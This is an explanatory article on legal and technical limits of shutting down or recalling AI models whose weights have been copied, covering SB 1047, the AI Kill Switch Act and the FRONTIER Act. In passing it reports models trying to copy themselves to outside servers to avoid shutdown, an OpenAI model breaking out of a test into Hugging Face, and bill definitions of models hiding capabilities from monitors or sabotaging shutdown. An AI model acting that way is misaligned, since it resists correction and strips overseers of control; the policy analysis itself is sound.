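# Emergency shutdown and recall of AI models when copies exist outside the developer's control

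## What a model's weights are and what it means to withdraw them

If an AI model turns out to be dangerous after people have begun to use it, an emergency shutdown stops it from running, and a recall tries to get it back from those who already have it or disable their copies. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written or proposed rules of both kinds, and several of these rules assume that the company that built the model can carry out the order. That is true when the model runs only on the company's computers. But a trained model is a set of computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without the company's help or knowledge.

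### Weights, inference and hosted services

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a question. A 2024 report on models with widely available weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes them as values that the model acquires in training, when the developer runs it on many examples. Running a model also requires software and a description of its architecture (the plan for the sequence of calculations), but the weights hold the results of training.

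The files are large but easy to move. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and the copy works just as well. A developer that gets a file back therefore learns nothing about other copies, whereas a manufacturer that gets a faulty car back knows that the car is off the road.

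Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, needs far less hardware than training. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used for AI) to train and then run on a cluster of only a few.

Most people who use the leading models never hold any weights. They use a hosted service, either by typing into a website or an app or by having their own software send requests through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules that lets one program call another. The request travels to a server that holds the weights and runs inference, and only the output travels back. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model this way can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. To switch off the service,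 it only has to make the server stop answering, which leaves users with their old outputs and nothing they can run.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. Users run it on their own or rented computers, without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, places such models towards one end of a scale that runs from models no outsider can use, through hosted apps and APIs, to models published with their training code and data. The important difference for recall is whether outsiders can get the weights themselves. If a hosting site such as Hugging Face removes the files, new users will have trouble finding them, which deters many casual abusers. But everyone who has already downloaded the files still has them and can pass them on. According to *Open Technical Problems in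 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

A model offered through an API may also have weights that anyone can download. This was true of four of the models tested through hosted services in *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which measures how reliably language models operate particle-physics software. Closing one such service removes only one way to use the model, since any other company can host the same files.

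Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose), compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or remove the refusals that the developer trained into them. The developer's filters for screening requests and answers are not part of the weights, and a holder who also receives the filters can turn them off. An order to stop "the model" therefore leaves unclear whether a modified copy counts as the same model. Privacy lawyers face a similar difficulty when someone asks for the removal of personal data from a trained model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on tests for anonymous data, treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment.

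### Six words for stopping a model

Writers on the subject use "shutdown", "recall" and "withdrawal" loosely, sometimes for the same action. The differences matter because each action leaves different things in place.

*Shutdown* means stopping a model from running. A company can shut down a chatbot model by making all its servers refuse requests to it. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed plan for incidents with advanced AI, lists four kinds of shutdown: taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the part of the data centre where it runs, decommissioning it (which includes destroying the associated data or equipment), and a moratorium, under which the developer may not redeploy it until an independent reviewer approves. A model taken off the market can still run inside the company, and one without power can start again when the power returns. O'Brien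 and colleagues wrote their plan for models whose developer controls access, and they regard the same restrictions as largely unenforceable for open models. The best-known statutory version of the term, the "full shutdown" in California's vetoed bill SB 1047, had the same limit.

A *halt order* is a binding instruction from a government to suspend or restrict a model, such as a ministry telling a company to stop serving a model by midnight. The order can require a shutdown, which the operator then carries out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows what such an order can include. An official finds that a serious incident has occurred and orders the company to act, for instance by stopping inference, ending users' access or shutting the system down. The company then preserves the weights and usage records, notifies users as far as practicable, and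 confirms that it has complied, which the government verifies for itself.

*Deprecation* is a developer's planned retirement of a model from its own service. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, marked Claude Opus 4.1 as deprecated on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. The model kept working between those dates, but requests to a retired model fail. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, which is reasonable for customers who have to move their software but no use in an emergency. This routine process shows that a company can remove a model from its own service, but it gives no evidence about copies elsewhere.

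*Withdrawal* and *recall* come from product law, and *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, defines both. A withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. For example, a distributor stops selling a triage program to hospitals, but the hospitals that already have it keep using it. A recall applies to systems that have reached their users, and aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of them. For example, the maker of the triage program disables it in every hospital that bought it. The European Commission's version of *Article 3* and the artificialintelligenceact.eu version, which marks the 2026 amendments, use the same wording for both terms.

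Both definitions classify a measure by its aim, so a recall that retrieves half the copies is still a recall. The definition of recall covers systems made available to "deployers", which the Act defines as people and bodies using a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home as a hobby is therefore not a deployer. Both definitions also refer to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, and the Act defines general-purpose models separately. Taking a product out of service may therefore leave the weights inside it untouched.

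*Deletion* means erasing the weights from the company's servers and backups, along with any checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training). A shutdown that goes as far as decommissioning can include deletion but doesn't have to. Deletion is very hard to prove. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads many copies over many chips, and that a developer could secretly extract one much more easily than an outside thief could. Even a developer that had erased everything might be unable to convince a foreign government of it. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

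Shutdown and deletion can also conflict. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. The House bill would require a company under a halt order to preserve the weights, presumably so that investigators can study what went wrong. In both cases the weights still exist after the shutdown, and the public depends on the company to keep them unused and safe from theft.

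### Five places a copy can sit

How much any of these measures can achieve depends on where the copy is and who operates the hardware. That operator is the copy's host. An outside copy is one on hardware the developer cannot switch off, whether the developer released it, licensed it, or lost it through a leak or theft.

| Where the copy sits | Who can stop it | Whom a government can order to act | Who knows that it exists |
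|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | The developer | The developer; outsiders know of the service, though perhaps not of backups and checkpoints |
| A cloud partner's servers, under contract | The company that operates the service; the other company only through the contract | The partner and the developer | Both companies |
| A customer's private deployment | The customer | The customer; the developer only as far as its contract gives it a say | The customer and the developer, unless the customer has made further copies |
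| A public download | Each host that runs a copy | The download platform, to remove the file; any host that officials can identify | Everyone knows of the release, and nobody has a list of the copies |
| A thief's machine | The thief, or a cloud company whose machines the thief rents | Nobody, until someone finds the thief or the host | Perhaps only the thief |

When customers reach a model through a cloud partner, the company that operates the service decides when to retire the model, and that company is not always the cloud partner. Anthropic runs some of the Claude services offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its retirement dates apply there. Amazon sets the retirement schedule for Bedrock, and Google sets it for the version of Claude that it manages on Google Cloud. A developer's decision to retire a model therefore does not retire it everywhere, even among companies that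 are on good terms and have signed contracts. In an emergency, the developer would have to ask any partner that operates its own service to withdraw the model, and the partner would probably do so within hours.

In a private deployment, the customer receives the weights and runs them on its own machines, so the developer knows who has the files. HEPToolBench does not count commercial private deployment as open-weight. That is right commercially, but private deployment and public release differ less when it comes to recall. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* puts weights shared with a known partner in the same class as openly published weights, as releases that nobody can withdraw. Barnett is a little more hopeful, suggesting that authorities might manage to stop weights shared with a limited group from spreading further, though verifying that no member had made another copy would be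 extremely difficult. Knowing who the customer is helps officials serve a recall order, but it helps them much less in confirming that the order has worked. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly advise developers to take particular care where partners have access to weights.

Once a model can be publicly downloaded, the ability to act is spread across many parties. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy the model as the main remaining points of control, since the developer no longer controls users' access. Large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, as the NTIA observes, and the owners of those data centres can be identified and contacted. A small model can run on a private computer, with no such operator to contact.

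A developer may not know that its weights have been stolen, whereas it knows when it has published them. Until it discovers the theft, officials have no reason to issue an order.

### Addressee, ability, check

A power to shut down or recall a model must meet three conditions for each copy. The law must be able to impose the duty on an identifiable person or company. That person or company must be able to stop the copy. And someone else must be able to check that it has stopped.

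Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. The developer of an open-weight model is easy to identify but cannot stop the copies that others run. A thief could shut down a stolen copy immediately, but officials don't know whom to order to do so. A licensed customer can be known and able to comply, yet still leave a backup on a disk that inspectors never see. The recipient of an order must also be within the government's jurisdiction, and a host in another country may be easy to identify but outside it.

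An inspector can confirm that a known copy has stopped running by examining the servers or the records of their use, and the House bill provides for audits and on-site inspections of this kind. But no inspection of the developer's premises can rule out an unknown copy running somewhere else.

The idea that stopping a system takes more than a switch is older in law than in AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI with escalators, process plants and railways, and distinguishes what can technically be interrupted from who has the authority to interrupt it. Perez argues that many actors share control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another. Copied weights pose the same problem more simply, because each host has a complete model and can run it without the others. Perez also asks what evidence should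 justify a stop and whose knowledge should count in the decision. These questions come before the three steps, which begin once an official has decided to order a stop.

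## The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to have a means of shutdown in place before they started training any of the largest AI models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Its drafts are still useful because legislators changed their minds several times between April and August about which copies a developer should have to be able to stop.

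### What the duty was and who owed it

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the numbers of operations, while the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the most advanced models used roughly a tenth of the required computing power.

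SB 1047 defined a developer as anyone who performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one heavily enough to pass the second threshold. Earlier drafts had a looser definition, covering anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model but exempting cluster operators, app builders and end users. The committee's staff saw a loophole in the exemptions: if OpenAI bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model, it might claim to be a cluster operator and escape the bill. Their replacement closed the loophole. It also meant that a company hosting a model that someone else had trained was not a developer and did not owe the developer's shutdown duty, however many users it had.

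The bill required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. Unlike the federal bills of 2026, it gave no official the power to decide when to use that capability. Each developer had to write a safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown, publish a redacted copy, and show the whole document to the state's Attorney General on request. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. When carrying out a full shutdown, a developer also had to take into account, as appropriate, whether the sudden loss of the model could disrupt critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

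The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million line, that is about $10 million and then $30 million. The 20 March version also included two stronger remedies, a court order for a full shutdown and an order to delete the model and its weights (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The final text mentions neither, but it allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". A judge could perhaps still have ordered a shutdown, but a developer would have had more room to contest the order.

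### How the definition of full shutdown narrowed

At its hearing on 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty as the ability to carry out a full shutdown or use a "kill switch". The California Legislature's draft of 8 April defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The draft used "person" for individuals and companies of every kind, not only the developer. Read literally, it required the developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop.

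A developer could avoid the duty by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had hazardous capabilities. Without that certification, nobody who published weights could have complied. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open models worried that only developers of closed models could meet the requirement.

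In response, the California Legislature's draft of 5 June limited the relevant computers to those of the model's original developer or of "a person that operates a computing cluster". It also excluded any model that the user had received under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. Open-weight licences usually work like this, since anyone who accepts the standard terms may download the files. The exception would not have covered a customer who negotiated a private deployment.

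Because the definition referred to cluster operators, the developer's duty extended to copies on other companies' clusters. If a thief had put stolen weights on a large cluster, the developer would have needed some way to stop that copy, with no licence to rely on and no access to the machines.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, still opposed the requirement. It argued in its letter that the bill would hinder open release by forcing developers to design a shutdown switch into each model and making them responsible for "downstream uses over which they have no control". It called the June exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient", and said liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

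The Assembly committee's staff accepted part of this. Their analysis for the hearing on 18 June described the requirement as "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and proposed a shorter definition. A full shutdown would now mean stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The staff reasoned that a developer could put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs the model instead of in the model itself, and that derivatives outside the developer's control would no longer count. They added that the open-source community "can rest easy", because downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The committee also quotes two of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, but in those passages they defend safeguards in general and don't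 discuss shutdown.

The amendment depended on what counted as a derivative. The bill's list began with "an unmodified copy of a covered model", so even a plain download was a derivative. Under earlier drafts, derivatives were exempt from most of the rules, so a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. The staff made developers responsible for derivatives in general but limited the shutdown duty to the derivatives that a developer controls.

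The wording of 18 June still had two weaknesses. It listed covered models without requiring that the developer control them, so someone could have argued that a developer was still responsible for stopping a model it had released. It also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the three items, so a developer that could only halt training might have claimed to comply. The California Legislature's draft of 22 August fixed both problems by defining a full shutdown as stopping all three items, the second of which was "a covered model controlled by a developer". The text sent to the governor kept this wording.

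LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four amended versions after the June hearing, dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and the last correction came in one of them. It is unclear who asked for it. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, attributes many of the final amendments to Anthropic, but that doesn't show that Anthropic asked for this one. Wiener had promised the committee in June that he would keep refining the bill's terminology, so the correction may just have been part of that work.

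Read literally, the successive definitions would have covered these copies:

| Version | Developer's own servers | Download on a home computer | Stolen copy on another company's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 June | Yes | No | Yes |
| Committee text, 18 June | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| 22 August and final text | Yes | No | No |

The final definition avoided requiring the impossible by covering only copies that the developer could already stop. That was a sensible limit on what a law can demand of one company, but it did nothing about outside copies. The duty still had some value, because a developer that controls a model may be slow to switch it off or have no plan for doing so.

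The bill never defined "controlled", and some arrangements would have been hard to classify. A developer that runs its own model on rented servers clearly controls it. But if a cloud partner operates the service under a contract that lets the developer withdraw the model, the developer can demand a shutdown, while the partner's engineers have to carry it out. A court could reasonably have decided either way on whether the developer controlled that copy.

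### What the amendments left of the open-weight objection

Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, was among the bill's critics. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Under the final text, the shutdown duty could not have done this, because a developer that published its weights would have needed a switch only for its own servers and would have had no duty to stop anyone else's copy.

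Other parts of the bill could still have prevented a release. They barred developers from making a covered model or a derivative available for public use if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. When testing a model, developers had to consider what other people might do to it afterwards, such as fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. A harm counted only if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled it, so publishing the weights could count as a contribution.

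So the Chamber of Commerce was wrong about the final shutdown duty and partly right about responsibility for other people's uses. The original developer remained responsible for the safety of a fine-tuned model until the user's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the minimum used to train a covered model. Yet OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. The staff shared some of the Chamber's doubts, writing that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety over such a range. Their solution was to let the state revise the threshold from 2027.

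The Chamber and the staff disagreed about whether a developer should answer for uses that it cannot stop. The Chamber thought this unfair because a developer can neither foresee nor block every use. The staff thought the burden modest because the bill would prohibit a release only in extreme cases. The staff's position is stronger in one respect, since a developer cannot take back a published model. The decision to publish is its last chance to control the risk, so a rule that applies before release can prevent harm that a shutdown duty cannot. But this does not settle how much risk is unreasonable, and under the bill a cautious company might have withheld a model that would have done no harm.

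### The duty on operators of computing clusters

The bill imposed a separate duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, including cloud companies that rent them out. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, that could train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ operations of a covered model in about eleven and a half days, but real training would take longer because it runs below the theoretical maximum.

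The duty applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then needed written procedures for identifying the customer, recording the means of payment, and assessing whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to keep the internet addresses the customer logged in from and the date and time of each access, and keep records of its procedures for seven years for the Attorney General. It also had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any resources in use "to train or operate models" that the customer controlled.

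The words "or operate" extended the switch to inference as well as training. They also made the cluster duty wider than the developer's in one respect, since the operator's switch had to work on models that belonged to somebody else. But the drafting was careless. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping models controlled by a developer, then used the same term for switching off a customer's machines. A customer running someone else's model is not its developer, and the operator's lawyer might have exploited the mismatch. The more natural reading is that "resources" meant the machines, whatever was running on them.

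The Assembly committee amended this duty in June. The earlier text had required operators to be able to enact a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency", and the new text removed that condition and named the resources to be stopped. The amendments also required operators to assess whether a customer intended to *train* a covered model, instead of whether the customer intended to *deploy* one. The training question suited a bill about new and very large models, but the deployment question would have been more useful for finding outside copies, since a thief with a finished model does not need to train it.

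The bill capped an operator's penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one, and $10 million in total for related violations. The cap for a first violation was about one two-hundredth of the most a developer could pay over the cheapest covered model.

### Three outside copies under the final text

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a covered model and runs them on a server abroad. The stolen file counts as a derivative because it is an unmodified copy, but the developer does not control it. The developer could therefore meet the definition of full shutdown by switching off its own servers while the thief's copy kept running. The April draft would have required the developer to shut down the stolen copy too, which no developer could do. The final text relied instead on prevention, requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections, appropriate to the risk, against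 attackers as capable as "advanced persistent threats", meaning well-resourced groups that can keep trying for a long time. It also required the developer to report a theft within 72 hours of learning of it, but neither measure would have shut down the stolen copy.

The cluster duty was not limited to machines in California, but the state would probably also have been unable to enforce it against the foreign host, which had no business there. A thief with a private server would not have been using a computing cluster, so the duty would not have applied.

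The second case is a customer's fine-tuned version, for which the duty would have depended on where the fine-tuning happened. Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own service and never receive the weights. The developer controls the resulting model and would have had to include it in a full shutdown, even if the customer had built a business on it. If the customer fine-tuned a private deployment, the developer would have had to stop that version only if the contract or software gave the developer enough control.

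A customer that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have become a developer with its own shutdown duty. This would have been useful because it placed the duty on the party that could carry it out. However, few customers would have passed the threshold, and the rest could have run their modified copies without needing a shutdown switch.

The definition of a derivative also contained a mistake. The final text counted a copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a derivative only if the tuning cost *more* than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then $10 million buys 10²⁵, so only copies fine-tuned with between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have qualified. Most fine-tuning costs far less. The committee's June text had no cost condition, which suggests a drafting error. A court might have repaired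 it by treating a cheaply tuned copy as still a covered model, since its original training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. Otherwise the developer could have left its customers' cheaply tuned models running on its own servers during a "full" shutdown.

In the third case, the copy runs on rented machines in California. If the developer rents them, it controls the model and must be able to stop it. If a thief or a downloader rents them, the developer has no duty, and the operator of the machines has one only if the customer uses enough computing power to trigger it.

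The duty on cluster operators usually would not have covered a stolen model, because by Barnett's estimate a few GPUs are enough to run a leading model. A customer that rented a thousandth of the smallest cluster covered by the bill could perform at most 10¹⁷ operations per second and would need almost 32 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶, so a thief running the model for a small group would have stayed far below it. An operator that had built a switch for its largest customers could probably have used it on small ones too, and cloud companies can generally close an account anyway, but the bill did not require either.

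The cluster duty could have reached a stolen copy on a Californian cloud if the thief operated on a very large scale and someone else discovered the theft. A thief selling access to many thousands of people might have crossed the threshold. The operator would then have had the customer's details, a log of its connections and a way to shut down the machines, but nothing required it to find out which model the customer was running or to turn the machines off. Running the model would not in itself have breached the bill, because its duties fell on developers, cluster operators and auditors. The Attorney General would have needed another law, such as one against theft, to obtain an order.

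### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) attributes the veto to his concern about which models the bill covered.

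That concern also affects the shutdown duty, because the bill selected models by the amount and cost of their training, and a smaller model can be dangerous too. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had acknowledged that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be capable of causing a critical harm, and that models at 10²⁶ might turn out to be harmless. They also noted that if 10²⁶ operations came to cost less than $100 million, a model of that size would fall outside the bill, and only the legislature could change the dollar figure. Developers of cheaper models would then have needed no shutdown capability even for their own servers. Lower thresholds would have brought more developers under the duty, but would not have extended it to copies outside the developers' control.

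The veto kept SB 1047 from becoming law, so any shutdown duty in a later state law has to come from that law's own text. The two main successors are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Commentators usually describe both as transparency laws, which rely on published safety plans and incident reports. If that description is fair, neither law requires developers to build a means of full shutdown, but only the enacted text could rule out a narrower shutdown clause.

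## Halt and recall orders in the United States and the European Union

Under SB 1047, each company would have decided when to use its shutdown switch. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give that decision to a cabinet secretary. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The House bills and the AI Act let officials order a company to act, but not switch off a server themselves. An order's effect on a copy outside the developer's control therefore depends on whom the order binds.

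### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Secretary of Homeland Security would require certain companies to keep the technical means of stopping their AI systems, and could order them to use those means. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would not get access to the companies' servers or a switch of its own.

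The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must then meet three conditions:

- It operates the system, or another system that incorporates it.
- It offers the system to third parties through an API, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

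Companies that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering, among other factors, how developers make their weights available.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so it could exclude the newest models. A company that launched a model in March 2027 would have earned nothing from it in 2026, so on a strict reading the bill would not apply to that model until January 2028, however many people used it. The drafters probably had in mind a product such as a chatbot, which keeps earning revenue under the same name while the company replaces its model, and the bill does refer to systems rather than models. The Secretary could settle this by rule.

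The bill's conditions do not require the company to have trained the model. A cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model operates it and offers it to third parties, so it would be covered if that model brought in $500 million. SB 1047 would not have imposed the developer's duty on such a host. But few hosts will earn that much from one downloaded model, and the bill would not apply to the rest.

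Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Another is a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring it or shutting it down. Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, and so does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

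Only the first kind of incident requires damage, so the department could act against a model that had evaded its monitors even if no one had been hurt. But the incident must already have happened, so strong evidence that a model would soon help someone attack a power grid would not be enough.

The bill does not count events during red-teaming (structured tests designed to find flaws) or other structured testing as incidents. That exclusion creates a problem for the bill's rationale. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent events. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had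 not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent working on another company's servers has left. This might overcome the testing exclusion, but OpenAI still would not have offered the unreleased model to third parties.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It may require the company to stop the whole system or only suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. For example, if a coding agent began attacking other companies' networks, the department might order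 the company to cut off the agent's internet access and leave the rest of the service running.

The company must carry out the order's other duties, from preserving the weights to confirming that it has complied, "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours. The usage records it must keep could help with outside copies, because they may show where a copied file went. If the company objects, it has 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while it waits. The petition fails automatically if the Secretary does not decide within five days, so a company that petitions at the last moment could spend up to a week offline before it has an answer. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for review. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

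Most violations, such as failing to maintain the shutdown capability, would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. Violating the emergency provisions would cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, the penalty would reach $500 million after 25 days, equal to the revenue that brings a company under the bill. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider any good-faith efforts to comply. The Secretary may also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief", presumably including an injunction.

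### Outside copies under the AI Kill Switch Act

If someone stole the weights of a covered system and ran them on rented servers, the thief would probably not be a covered entity, so the Secretary could not use the bill to order the thief to stop. A thief who used the model privately would not be offering it to anyone, and one who sold access would be unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The Secretary could not order the company renting out the servers to stop either, unless it also sold access to the model and earned enough from it to be covered.

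The list of incidents also omits theft by a person, such as an employee copying the weights onto a disk, although it includes a model acquiring its own weights. A theft could still lead to a covered incident if the thief used the copy in an attack that killed ten people. The bill refers to conduct that is unintended by "a developer or operator", so it might be enough that the developer did not intend the attack, but a court could also decide that harm the operator intended does not count. Even on the broader reading, the Secretary's order would go to the developer, which has no access to the thief's servers.

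The bill lists the case of a model that escapes with its own weights, and its supporters had this danger in mind. The press release from Lieu's office includes a statement by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, that models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. If a covered system did this outside a test, the Secretary could order the company to shut it down. The company would stop its own servers and confirm that it had done so. Inspectors would check that the company had complied with the order, not that the model had stopped everywhere, so the escaped copy would keep running.

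An aggressive official might read the order more broadly. The federal bill lacks SB 1047's limit to models that the developer controls, and requires a company to be able to "shut down such technology". If a company served a model through its API and also published the weights, the department could in theory demand that it stop the downloaded copies too, the same impossible duty that California's April draft created. The department would probably not fine a company for failing, since it must weigh good faith. It could also write a limit into its rules, where it must consider how developers make weights available, but developers that publish weights would have reason to worry until it did.

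### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) is a US House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Most of it concerns published safety plans and outside verification. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The section applies regardless of the company's revenue, and because it covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model of the kind involved in the Hugging Face breach.

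The Secretary must find that the company's activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

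An order under the FRONTIER Act requires a prediction of severe harm, while one under the AI Kill Switch Act requires an event that may have done no harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act on good evidence that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen, which Homeland Security could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security could issue an order because a model hid one of its abilities from its monitors, but Commerce would also have to connect the concealment with a possible catastrophe.

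Every emergency would begin with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination before completing the written finding. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer and lasts at most 45 days. Within the first 10 days, the developer may apply for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. If the developer applied on day 10 and the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. The Secretary could not simply renew the provisional order, because a second one against the same activity requires materially different facts.

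A final order requires the written finding, including its factual basis, and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Without a renewal, a halt can last at most 135 days. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. The Secretary can also issue a narrower order, such as one that bars new customers but lets existing hospital customers continue, or one that allows internal use only on computers with specified security measures.

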